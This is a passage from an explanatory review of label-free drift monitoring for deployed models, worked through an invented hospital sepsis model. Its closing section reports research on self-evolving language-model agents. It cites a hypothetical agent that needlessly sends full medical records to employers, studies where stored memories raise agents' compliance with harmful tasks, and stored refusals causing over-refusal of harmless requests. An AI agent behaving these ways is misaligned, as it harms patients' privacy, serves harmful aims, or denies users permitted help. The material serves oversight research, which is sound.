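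Detectron, from 2023, trains a small group of models to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the new batch. The hospital would have to keep the training data available and train new models for every check.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with D3M. The last layer of their network produces a range of plausible scores for every answer instead of a single score. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's main predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this on many reference batches to set a limit, such as the rate that 90% of those batches stay below. D3M raises an alarm when a new batch's highest rate exceeds the limit. If the hospital's limit is 14%, a batch of 50 new patients that reaches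 24% triggers the alarm.

D3M is more convenient than Detectron but somewhat less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues compared the two methods on three harmful shifts, in heart-disease records, everyday photographs and tissue images, using batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases. Detectron had the higher detection rate in six of the nine comparisons. With batches of 50 heart patients, Detectron detected 82% of the shifts and D3M detected 69%, though D3M's rate varied widely between runs.

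D3M did well in a test on hospital records, where the model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, its performance dropped and D3M detected the change. All the other methods detected it too, which suggests that D3M's main benefit in such a case is fewer false alarms.

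The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct output for a given input hasn't changed. Its proof linking disagreement to harm also requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, but no rate can rise by more than that distance. If the distance is 20 percentage points, disagreement can rise by at most 20 points, while the proof requires 40. The condition therefore can't hold for any real shift, so only the experiments provide evidence that disagreement indicates harm.

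The paper also describes how D3M can fail when the deployed model is poorly trained. The model's alternatives may already disagree with it so often on reference patients that new patients can't raise the disagreement rate further. D3M then detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it gives a false alarm.

### CALD step by step

Nguyen and colleagues introduced CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) in the study of 14 shifts described earlier, published in November 2026. CALD monitors prior-fitted networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from millions of synthetic tables how to make predictions for a new table. The hospital would give such a network the records of diagnosed patients along with those of new patients, and the network would predict the missing diagnoses in one pass, without further training. Training a second network to disagree with the first would take far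 too much computation, so CALD briefly adjusts only the decoder, the final layers that turn the network's internal representation of a patient into a prediction.

At the hospital, with the settings of the main experiment, CALD would work as follows:

1. The overseer gives the network 1,024 diagnosed reference patients as examples and sets aside another 128 as the anchor set.
2. The network predicts the diagnoses of a batch of 128 new patients, and CALD stores these predictions.
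3. CALD adjusts the decoder in 50 small steps. Each step tries to lower the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is low when the network gives the correct answers for the anchor patients a high probability. The disagreement loss is low when the network gives its own stored predictions for the new patients a low probability.
4. CALD records the anchor loss after the last step and restores the original decoder.

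Before deployment, the overseer runs the same procedure on 50 batches of reference patients and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the resulting anchor losses. CALD raises an alarm when a new batch's final anchor loss is below that threshold.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign because it shows that the decoder can reverse its answers for the new patients and still get the anchor patients right. This can happen when the new patients lie elsewhere in the network's internal representation. If they resemble the anchor patients, the decoder can't reverse its answers for them without also getting the anchor patients wrong, so the anchor loss stays high.

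One of the 14 datasets contains hospital records of patients with diabetes. Emergency admissions serve as the reference and planned admissions as the new data. With TabPFN, the anchor loss ended at about 0.75 for emergency patients and about 0.4 for planned ones, so CALD usually raised an alarm. The low loss showed that the patients were different, but the difference happened to do no harm, as the network was 2.3 points more accurate on the planned admissions.

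### How well CALD separates harm from novelty

Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than

√(ln(1/0.05) / 1,280) = 4.8 percentage points

where 1,280 is the number of cases in each sample. This is the drop that chance would rarely exceed in samples of that size, not a judgment about how much error is acceptable. With ten times as many cases, the limit would be 1.5 points. In one "benign" shift, involving a bank's marketing calls before and after the financial crash of September 2008, the error rate rose from 9.8% to 14.1%. In another, with photographs of faces, it nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%. An overseer with a strict tolerance would want an alarm in both cases, though the benchmark counts it as false.

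The study compares CALD with 15 other methods that need no new answers. The table shows average results for some of the methods, separately for the seven harmful datasets and the seven benign ones. All the methods used thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms when there is no shift. Model confidence here means the highest probability the network gives to any answer. GradOrth measures how closely a case's internal representation follows directions common in the reference data.

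| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

MMD flags almost any shift, harmful or not. CALD with TabICL detects as many harmful shifts as MMD and raises far fewer false alarms on benign ones. But plain model confidence detects just as many harmful shifts and is only 12 points worse on benign ones. With TabPFN, CALD has no advantage over GradOrth. The paper's conclusion that CALD offers the best trade-off relies partly on picking the better of TabICL and TabPFN for each dataset, which an overseer can't do before the correct answers arrive.

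The difference between the networks can be large. On tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, CALD raised an alarm on every batch with TabICL but on only 19% of batches with TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's smaller decoder is the reason. Accuracy fell by about 15.5 points on heart patients from a Hungarian clinic, tested against a reference from Cleveland, and CALD missed 29% of those batches with either network.

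Adult Income, the most demanding of the benign shifts, uses US census records with men as the reference and women as the new data. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. Twelve of the 15 other methods raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD never did. The anchor loss separated the two groups perfectly, but it rose, and CALD reacts only to a fall. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't show that CALD identified the shift as harmless.

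The same reversal occurred in two other combinations of network and dataset. CALD had its best results on benign shifts in these two cases and the two on Adult Income, raising no alarm on 97% to 100% of benign batches. In all four, the statistic moved in the unexpected direction, and the theory doesn't explain why a harmless shift would cause this.

Nguyen and colleagues do explain why CALD can't measure harm exactly. For each kind of case, let r be its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the reference data. The rise in the error rate is then

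rise in error rate = average of (r − 1) × loss over the reference data

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cases that the model gets right drop out of the formula. If the 10% of patients whom the sepsis model gets wrong become twice as common, the error rate rises to 20%. If the mix changes only among the other 90%, nothing happens to the error rate, but the new patients look different and CALD may react. In simulated data, moving the inputs by 0.7 standard deviations along the boundary between two classes, which is harmless, rarely set off an alarm. Moving them by 2.1 did.

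As a remedy, the paper suggests raising an alarm only if the network's confidence has also dropped. This extra condition can remove false alarms but never add any. It could also suppress a correct alarm when a model is confidently wrong, as in the lactate example.

### What the guarantees leave out

CALD comes with a theorem that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches than for reference batches. In simplified form,

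average loss (reference) − average loss (shifted) ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − a small remainder

T is the number of training steps and η is the step size. γ measures how strongly forced disagreement on reference patients interferes with the anchor patients, ε measures how much the internal representations of shifted and anchor patients overlap, and B is a constant. The theorem is useful only if ε is smaller than γ/B, so the shifted patients have to be extremely different from the anchor patients.

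Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and the condition failed on all ten. They then measured directly whether forced disagreement interfered less with the anchor set on shifted data, as the proof assumes, and it did on nine of the ten. So the proposed mechanism seems real, but no proof covers shifts of the size the study tested.

With 50 calibration batches, a separate guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% + 1/(50 + 1), or about 7%, per batch. It applies only when the new batch comes from the same population as the reference batches, so it does not limit alarms about benign drift. Because the limit applies to each batch separately, the hospital, which fills about 23 batches a month, could have one or two false alarms in a month without any drift.

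The guarantee doesn't cover the main results either. For each dataset, the researchers chose the step size η using batches they knew were shifted, which an overseer waiting for an unknown shift doesn't have. They report that a step size fixed in advance gives similar detection on average and keeps false alarms close to the theoretical limit, so a hospital should use a fixed one.

### Monitoring the model's reasons

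Feature attributions, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input, also don't require correct answers. In the simple lactate model above, lactate contributes 0.8 × (the patient's reading − the average reading) to the score inside the exponent. An overseer can compare these contributions with those in the reference data, using the same tests as for raw inputs.

An advantage of attributions is that they don't change when an input the model ignores changes. A change in an important input stands out. With an average reading of 2, the switch of units raises the contribution for a typical patient from 0 to nearly 13. But attributions describe how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer was right. If the model uses age, the new housing district will change the attributions even if every prediction is correct.

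### Harm that leaves no trace in the inputs

All these methods can detect harm caused by an increase in the kind of patients the model handles badly, provided that something already marks those patients as difficult. ATC relies on the model's low confidence, the method of Amoukou and colleagues on a pattern of past errors, and disagreement tests on a lack of similar patients in the reference data. If patients with rare conditions start arriving from the new housing district, any of the three could give a useful early warning.

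Suppose the new strain gives children the same fever and blood values as the old one but is far more dangerous, and that no more children fall ill than before. The inputs then have exactly the same distribution as in the reference data. Confidence, predicted errors, disagreement, anchor loss and attributions depend only on the inputs, the model and the old data, so their distributions don't change either. A monitor built on any of them raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without drift. Neither more records nor a better algorithm would help. The experiment with permuted answers described earlier showed this on nine of ten datasets.

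Nguyen and colleagues therefore list concept shift as out of scope for CALD. They also exclude pure label shift and errors in the data feed, which they would leave to simple checks before the monitor runs. For example, a daily check of the median lactate reading would reveal the ninefold jump on the first day.

A few correct answers can show whether a model is failing when no number of unlabeled records can. In the two worlds at the start of this section, the model is wrong for either 5% or 60% of the patients from the new district. Suppose the hospital picks ten of these patients at random, obtains their diagnoses quickly and concludes that the model is failing if it got three or more of them wrong. This rule is wrong about 1% of the time in either world.

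## Finding out what changed

If the sepsis model starts to fail, the hospital can pause it without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide whether to retrain the model, repair its data feed or ask doctors to examine the new cases. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after they surged, and Wong and colleagues could name dataset shift only as a possible reason for the surge.

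### Why the cause decides the response

The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse. The hospital had replaced its data software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Changing how the data entered the model fixed the problem.

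They also describe a change in what the data means, rather than how it is formatted. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were rarely positive unless the patient had had a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions. A positive result therefore no longer means what it did in the model's training data, and they recommend checking the model's outputs and retraining or tuning it.

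Misidentifying what changed can waste a lot of work or make a model worse. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested retraining on simulated streams. When the rule for the correct answer changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. When only the inputs changed, it raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and used 2,000 correct answers, which at the invented hospital means every diagnosis from 20 days of admissions. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that mistaking covariate shift for a change in how common a disease is can lead to a recalibration that makes a model's probabilities worse.

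| What changed | Example at the hospital | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients, within the range of the reference data | More young patients | None if risk stays within tolerance, otherwise recalibrate or retrain |
| The mix of patients, beyond that range | Newborns in a new maternity ward | Collect diagnoses for the new group before relying on the model |
| How the feed records the inputs | Lactate in new units | Repair the feed and keep the model |
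| The link between inputs and correct outputs | The new strain | Get new diagnoses and a doctor's judgment, then retrain |

### Betting that something has changed

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, propose a monitor that distinguishes some of these causes. It starts by ranking each new case by how strange it looks to the model. At the hospital, the strangeness score v could be the gap between the predicted risk of sepsis and the outcome, counted as 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis. With n earlier cases, the conformal p-value of a new case is

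p = (number of scores above v + u × number of scores equal to v) / (n + 1)

The second count includes the new case itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 49 of 999 earlier patients have a higher score than the new patient and none has an equal score, p is between 0.049 and 0.05.

As long as nothing changes, a new patient is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Small p-values become more common if the model starts to make bigger mistakes, and large ones become more common if the patients become easier to assess.

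The monitor then bets on the p-values, much as the sequential risk tests bet on errors. The gambler again starts with 1 unit of money, and each new case multiplies this wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the bet, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, and this one is a conformal test martingale. Ville's inequality applies here too, so an alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off when nothing has changed.

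A gambler who always bet on small p-values would typically have about 1% of the starting wealth left after 100 ordinary patients. Prinster and colleagues therefore divide the wealth among the three bets and move it between them at several speeds. The total then never falls below 0.2.

The null hypothesis here is much stricter than the one in the risk tests. Under it, the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they all come independently from one source. There is no tolerance, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11% would eventually set off the alarm, and so would an improvement.

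### Reweighting for a different mix of patients

To avoid alarms about harmless changes in the patient mix, WATCH gives each reference case a weight:

w(x) = frequency of inputs like x now / frequency of inputs like x in the reference data

The weights come from a classifier trained to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. Each earlier score then counts toward the p-value in proportion to its weight instead of equally.

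Suppose young patients made up 10% of the hospital's reference data and now make up 30% of admissions. Young patients are easier to assess, so an older patient's score is higher than a young patient's 90% of the time. Without weights, the average p-value is 0.86 for young patients and 0.46 for older ones. With 10% young patients, the overall average is 0.50, as it should be. With 30%, it rises to 0.58, and a bet on large p-values gains 8% per patient on average, so an alarm will follow. Giving each young reference patient a weight of 3 and each older one a weight of 7/9 lowers the two averages to 0.78 and 0.38. The overall average for the new mix is then 0.50 again, and the bet gains nothing on average.

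WATCH begins to use weights in its main martingale once a second martingale, which monitors only the inputs, crosses a threshold. The second martingale's strangeness score is the distance from a patient's record to the most similar reference records, so it can be computed without diagnoses.

An alarm from the weighted martingale means that the correct output for a given input has changed or that the weights are wrong. Weights go badly wrong when the new patients have few counterparts in the reference data, because no weight can make up for cases that aren't there. Together, the two martingales give four readings:

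| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The third row is the least reliable. An early flu season changes both the symptoms on the wards and what they imply, and it could set off both martingales even though every symptom is familiar. So could any concept shift that coincides with a new mix of patients.

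### How well WATCH works

Prinster and colleagues first tested harmless shifts. In a US survey of medical spending, they made the respondents younger and better educated after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's predicted range for each person's spending still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. A standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not, and its ranges became narrower. The same happened with the alarms in a test on photographs, when more than half the images were clean and the rest had slightly altered brightness. The weighted martingale raised an alarm when the alteration was strongest and 30% of the images were clean.

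They then created concept shifts by altering the correct answers, and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods, setting the tolerance to zero. The table shows the average number of cases until an alarm. In the first pair of columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the second pair, the methods may raise a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average, or about every 200 days at the hospital.

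| Dataset | WATCH, 1% ever | Risk test, 1% ever | WATCH, one per 20,000 | Risk detector, one per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict rule, but under the looser rule its lead was small or absent on two of the three datasets. Standard martingales without weights were just as fast, so the speed comes from betting on ranks and the weights only prevent unnecessary alarms. The comparison is also of little use to an overseer who accepts a 5-point rise in errors, since WATCH cannot be set to tolerate one.

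Prinster and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the medical data with one mild covariate shift, one extreme covariate shift and one concept shift. In all three cases, the two martingales behaved as the table of readings predicts. These results are averages over 200 runs, which can hide wrong diagnoses in single runs. In a simulation, the team also found that whether a shift counts as mild or extreme depends on the classifier that supplies the weights. WATCH raised an alarm about a shift when the weights came from logistic regression, but adapted to the same shift without an alarm when they came from a small neural network.

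Oda's outside test of WATCH is less favorable. Oda rebuilt the method from its published code and ran it on streams of 20,000 records that changed halfway. The rebuilt version detected the sharp changes in the STAGGER stream within 34 to 51 records and identified pure covariate shift within 55 to 103. But it missed three of five weaker concept shifts, took 5,506 records to detect one of the other two, and raised false alarms on two of five streams without drift, whatever the threshold. Five streams is a small sample, and a rebuilt version may perform worse than the original.

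Oda's own monitor trains two classifiers to tell old records from new ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the correct answers. If the answers help tell the records apart, the link between inputs and answers has changed. In 40 simulated runs, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drift and identified every type of drift correctly, though it needed 500 to 1,650 records. When the correct answers arrived 2,000 records late, it detected concept shifts exactly 2,000 records later and covariate shifts as early as before. Late diagnoses would likewise delay only the weighted martingale in WATCH.

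*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that a standard conformal martingale adds new cases to the pool it ranks against, so cases from after a shift gradually come to look normal. WATCH freezes its pool when reweighting starts, but a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged and so never triggers reweighting. This weakness may matter more at a hospital than in the experiments by Prinster and colleagues, who put their concept shifts only 100 cases after deployment. In the 2026 paper, the median detection delay of a related martingale grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary cases.

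### What the guarantee assumes

The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed too broad a false-alarm guarantee. In the fifth, Prinster and colleagues added an assumption, called bag sufficiency, that the next case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. In their counterexample, the third of three yes-or-no observations depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value on its own is still evenly spread, but the second helps predict the third, so a gambler can gain 8.3% on average from a bet that should gain nothing. The gambler's wealth can then grow without any drift that the monitor is meant to detect.

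The correction doesn't affect WATCH's experiments, because the covariate-shift hypothesis they test already assumes that cases are independent. At a hospital, though, an infection can pass from one patient to the next, so recent cases predict the next one better than older cases do.

An appendix describes another gap, which arises because WATCH ranks every new patient against the same frozen reference cases. If the reference scores happen to be a little low, every later p-value comes out a little small, and the gambler slowly profits although nothing has changed. The guarantee holds only if the reference set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores, or if the hospital draws a fresh set for every patient.

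Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Premise Is the Problem* that dependence can cause such a monitor to raise false alarms in nearly every run. They studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead at every step, so two consecutive forecasts are scored against 95 of the same outcomes. In simulations without drift, a standard martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the outcomes didn't overlap, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they did. A sepsis model that predicts the next 24 hours once an hour has the same problem. The hospital could remove the overlap by scoring one prediction per patient, but any dependence between patients would remain.

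### Separating the patients from the records

WATCH treats the recorded inputs as the true ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them. One process produces the true inputs X and correct outputs Y in the population. A second process, the data pipeline, turns X into the recorded inputs X*, which are all the model receives. Either process can change while the other stays the same.

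Their main example is a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. A drop in recorded listening may mean that people are listening less and more of them will leave. It may also mean that the pipeline failed to match users with their listening records and filled in zeros, even though subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

Two standard methods for estimating performance without new answers each suit one of these cases. Importance weighting uses the same kind of weights as WATCH and averages the old losses with them:

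estimated risk now = average of w(x) × loss over the reference cases

If the sepsis model is wrong for 19% of young reference patients and 9% of older ones, its overall error rate is 10% when one patient in ten is young. When three in ten are young, its estimated error rate is 0.3 × 19% + 0.7 × 9% = 12%. This estimate is right if today's young patients resemble the earlier ones.

Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then gives each new record its partner's correct answer. If every lactate reading becomes nine times as large, the method pairs new and old readings in order from lowest to highest, so patients keep answers that suit their true condition. But if lactate has risen because the patients are sicker, the method pairs sick patients with healthier ones, whose answers are wrong for them.

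Leest and colleagues measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of departing users it catches. The table shows the average error over 30 draws.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
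| The pipeline recorded zero activity for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it did worse than assuming nothing had changed. When both changes happened at once, the overseer would have done better using neither method.

### Replaying faults on old cases

Counterfactual Model Testing reproduces the faults on old cases for which the correct answers are known. It has four steps:

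1. The overseer uses the pipeline's own records to find out which steps have changed, for example the share of failed matches, the age of the stored data or the software version.
2. The overseer applies the same faults to the reference records. If the pipeline now fails to match half the users, the overseer also deletes the matched data for a random half of the reference users and fills the gaps as the pipeline would.
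3. Importance weights adjust the reference cases to the current population, using only inputs or records that the faults haven't affected.
4. The model runs on the altered records, and the overseer compares its outputs with the known answers.

To estimate what a repair would achieve, the overseer runs the test again without one of the faults:

repair gain = performance with that fault undone − performance with all current faults

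Leest and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmark datasets and on data about streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans. They added six kinds of faults: missing fields, failed matches, stale stored data, delayed events, altered conversions and partial software updates. For missing data on streaming subscribers, the combined method's average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. On the benchmark datasets it was 0.026, compared with 0.040 and 0.122. But on the loan data with missing values, assuming no change in F1 gave a smaller error than the combined method. An average error of 0.068 is also still large for an overseer who wants to detect a drop of 0.05.

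Accounting for the current population also made estimates of repair gains more accurate on average for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

In these experiments, the researchers knew about every fault. They also tried a harder version with four faults at once, where the overseer had identified only some of them. Errors grew as the overseer identified fewer faults, but identifying one was enough for the method to beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure. The researchers didn't test cases where the overseer identifies the wrong fault, which is a real possibility when several systems change in the same month.

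### A churn model over twelve weeks

Leest and colleagues also tracked the streaming model over twelve weeks of real data, to which they added five faults. The correct answers arrived only after 37 days, so the weekly estimates had to be made without them.

The size of a fault is a poor guide to whether it is worth repairing. In week 6, the pipeline failed to match many users with their profiles, but repairing this would have helped little. A faulty conversion of payment types mattered most. In week 9, the most valuable repair by far was to correct the units of some money amounts. The method identified this repair but underestimated the gain. Without the adjustment for the current population, it would have rated the repair as slightly harmful. In week 12, restoring some stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

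The method missed the worst week, week 8, when performance dropped sharply even without the added faults and the share of users who left nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues didn't establish why. If users with the same recorded behavior had become more likely to leave, that would be a concept shift, which neither replayed faults nor importance weights can reproduce.

### The unit switch and the new strain

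After the laboratory switches lactate units, almost every record lies far from its nearest reference records. WATCH's input-only martingale then gets p-values near zero, each of which multiplies a bet on small p-values by nearly 1.5. It should raise an alarm within a day, like the input detectors described earlier. When the patients' diagnoses arrive, the weighted martingale also raises an alarm, because hardly any reference patients had such readings and the model is wrong about most of the patients who now have them. WATCH therefore classifies the change as extreme covariate shift. That describes the recorded data correctly, but it could lead the hospital to collect new cases and retrain the model, when dividing the new lactate readings by nine would fix the problem.

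Counterfactual Model Testing gives a better answer sooner if the feed records its units or software version. The overseer multiplies the reference patients' lactate readings by nine and runs the model on them. If the model then flags every patient, it is wrong about the 89% who don't have sepsis. Without the fault, the error rate is 10%, so the estimated repair gain is 79 percentage points. This estimate requires no new diagnoses.

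The results reverse for the new strain. The pipeline is working and the mix of patients has not changed, so Counterfactual Model Testing has nothing to replay and still estimates a 10% error rate. WATCH suits this case. Prinster and colleagues use a strain that is especially severe in children as their example of concept shift, in a simulation where age is the only input. The input-only martingale stays low, while the other rises as the diagnoses arrive.

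At the invented hospital, a martingale covering all patients would rise slowly. Suppose the children's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 1. Children are 5% of patients, so the overall average drops only from 0.50 to about 0.49. Even with the best bet size known in advance, the martingale would need about 4,900 patients, or seven weeks, to grow from 1 unit to 100. A separate martingale for children, betting on small p-values from the start, would need about 22 children, or less than five days. Neither time includes the wait for diagnoses.

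### When the two diagnoses conflict

A recording fault can produce values that look normal. Suppose a simplified sepsis model raises an alert whenever lactate is high. Of 2,000 patients, 200 have high lactate, and 110 of these have sepsis. Another 110 have sepsis with normal lactate. The model raises 90 false alerts and misses 110 cases, so it is wrong for 200 patients, or 10%. Now suppose the data feed loses half of the lactate readings at random and replaces each with a normal value.

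The records show 100 patients with high lactate instead of 200, and 165 of the 1,900 patients recorded as normal have sepsis. The chance of sepsis with a normal reading has risen from 6.1% to 8.7%. The patients have not changed, but in the records the same input now goes with a different chance of sepsis, which is concept shift by definition. The filled-in values are ordinary, so WATCH's input-only martingale may stay low while the weighted one slowly rises. In that case the diagnosis is concept shift. If the input-only martingale reacts to the falling number of high readings, the diagnosis may change to extreme covariate shift.

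Counterfactual Model Testing would correctly diagnose a pipeline fault if the feed marks filled-in values. If the feed doesn't mark them, the patients appear to have become healthier, and importance weighting estimates that the error rate has dropped to 8.1%. The error rate has actually risen slightly, to 10.5%, and the model now misses 165 of the 220 sepsis cases instead of 110.

The hospital can settle most such conflicts by checking the feed first and the diagnoses second. The feed is quicker to check. Staff can look up when the laboratory last changed its software, which units it sends, how many values the feed filled in, and whether the change affects all patients or only those from one laboratory. If the logs are silent, staff can compare the model's inputs with the laboratory's original results for a random sample of patients. One patient is almost enough to reveal a change of units.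 If a fault affects one record in ten, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. (A person may also have corrupted the records on purpose, which a later section covers.)

If the inputs match the original results, the hospital needs diagnoses, but only for a small random sample, as with the new housing district. A sample of 20 children would take about four days of admissions, and six or more errors among them would be very unlikely if the error rate were still 10% and almost certain if it were 50%. For methods that reweight old cases, *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly leaves problems that diagnostics can't detect without labels to a labeled audit.

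If the inputs don't match, the hospital should rerun the model on corrected readings for patients whose diagnoses it knows. If the extra errors disappear, the broken feed caused them. If they remain, something else has changed too.

A change in how diagnoses are recorded can also cause drift. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of sepsis records after the US government introduced new billing codes. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the death rate among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. WATCH would probably classify this as concept shift, and Counterfactual Model Testing doesn't cover changes in how labels are recorded. A doctor could tell whether the disease or the coding had changed by applying one fixed definition of sepsis to charts from before and after the new codes.

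Some shifts will remain unexplained. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping how each quantity in a system depends on the others, then following a shift upstream, first to the responsible team, then to a component, and finally to events outside the organization. The researchers have not yet evaluated the method. Its possible outcomes include "cannot determine", for a shift that no known outside event explains and that could still come from an undetected fault or a cause missing from the map.

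## Drift in language-model agents that change while in use

The hospital's sepsis model changes only when someone retrains or replaces it, but a language-model agent can change every day. Such an agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to work through a task in steps with tools such as email or a calendar. Suppose the hospital has an agent that books appointments and answers requests for medical records.

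An agent may change when the company that provides its model replaces it with a new version, and the agent may also change itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if some measure of success guides its changes, the changes last beyond a single session, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step.

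Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list four parts that can change. The agent can retrain the model on data that it generates itself. It can add to its memory, a store of notes about past tasks from which it retrieves a few for each new task. It can write or download new tools, and it can rearrange its workflow, the sequence of steps by which it handles a task. One round of change has the form

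new agent = update(old agent, record of the task, feedback)

If the feedback covers only whether the task succeeded, nothing in this loop preserves the agent's other good qualities.

### Why accuracy is the wrong loss

Suppose other clinics complain about incomplete files, and the hospital's agent stores a note to always attach the full record. The agent handles 1,000 requests a month. Twenty come from employers, who need to know only whether someone was in the hospital on a certain day. Before the note, the agent completed 800 requests a month and never sent an employer more than necessary. Now it completes 900, but it sends the full medical record for 12 of the 20 employer requests.

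The share of failed requests has fallen from 20% to 10%, while needless disclosure to employers has risen from 0% to 60%. The requests and the right response to each are unchanged. In the notation of the first section, P(X, Y) has stayed the same and the model f has changed. Detectors that compare inputs would therefore detect no change, and an error-based detector such as DDM would record an improvement. The overseer will notice the harm only by measuring disclosure as a separate loss.

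The comparison also has to use the same tasks for both versions of the agent. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, define safety as the probability that an agent respects the safety constraint attached to a task, and they count a decline when

safety after the updates < safety before the updates

on the same distribution of tasks.

### Memories from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether memories from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe. The study used seven language models and never changed their weights, the internal numbers that training sets. The agents first did ordinary tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household and stored what they had learned. They then received harmful instructions, with the three most relevant memories added to each step.

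With a fixed set of memories, the agents carried out more of the harmful instructions in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, and 3 to 12 points on the household benchmark.

In a second set of experiments, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. The rate of harmful behavior rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. An overseer should compare the agent with its original version, because a comparison with last week's version can miss a slow decline.

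Memories also lengthen the model's input, which can itself affect the model's behavior. To test for this effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful BrowserART tasks each agent carried out.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
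| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase, so the content of the memories must be responsible. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of those memories described how to do a task, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, but not when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agent less safe.

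Some of the apparent decline in safety is a gain in competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent produce its output in the right format. Before it had the memory, the agent was "safe" because it could not complete the task. The harm to a user is the same whatever the cause, but these cases suggest that a low rate of harmful behavior in a weak agent is poor evidence of good judgment.

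When the agents were given both harmless and harmful tasks, storing examples of refusals reduced the unsafe behavior but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. The hospital would therefore need to measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful disclosures.

### Self-training and new tools

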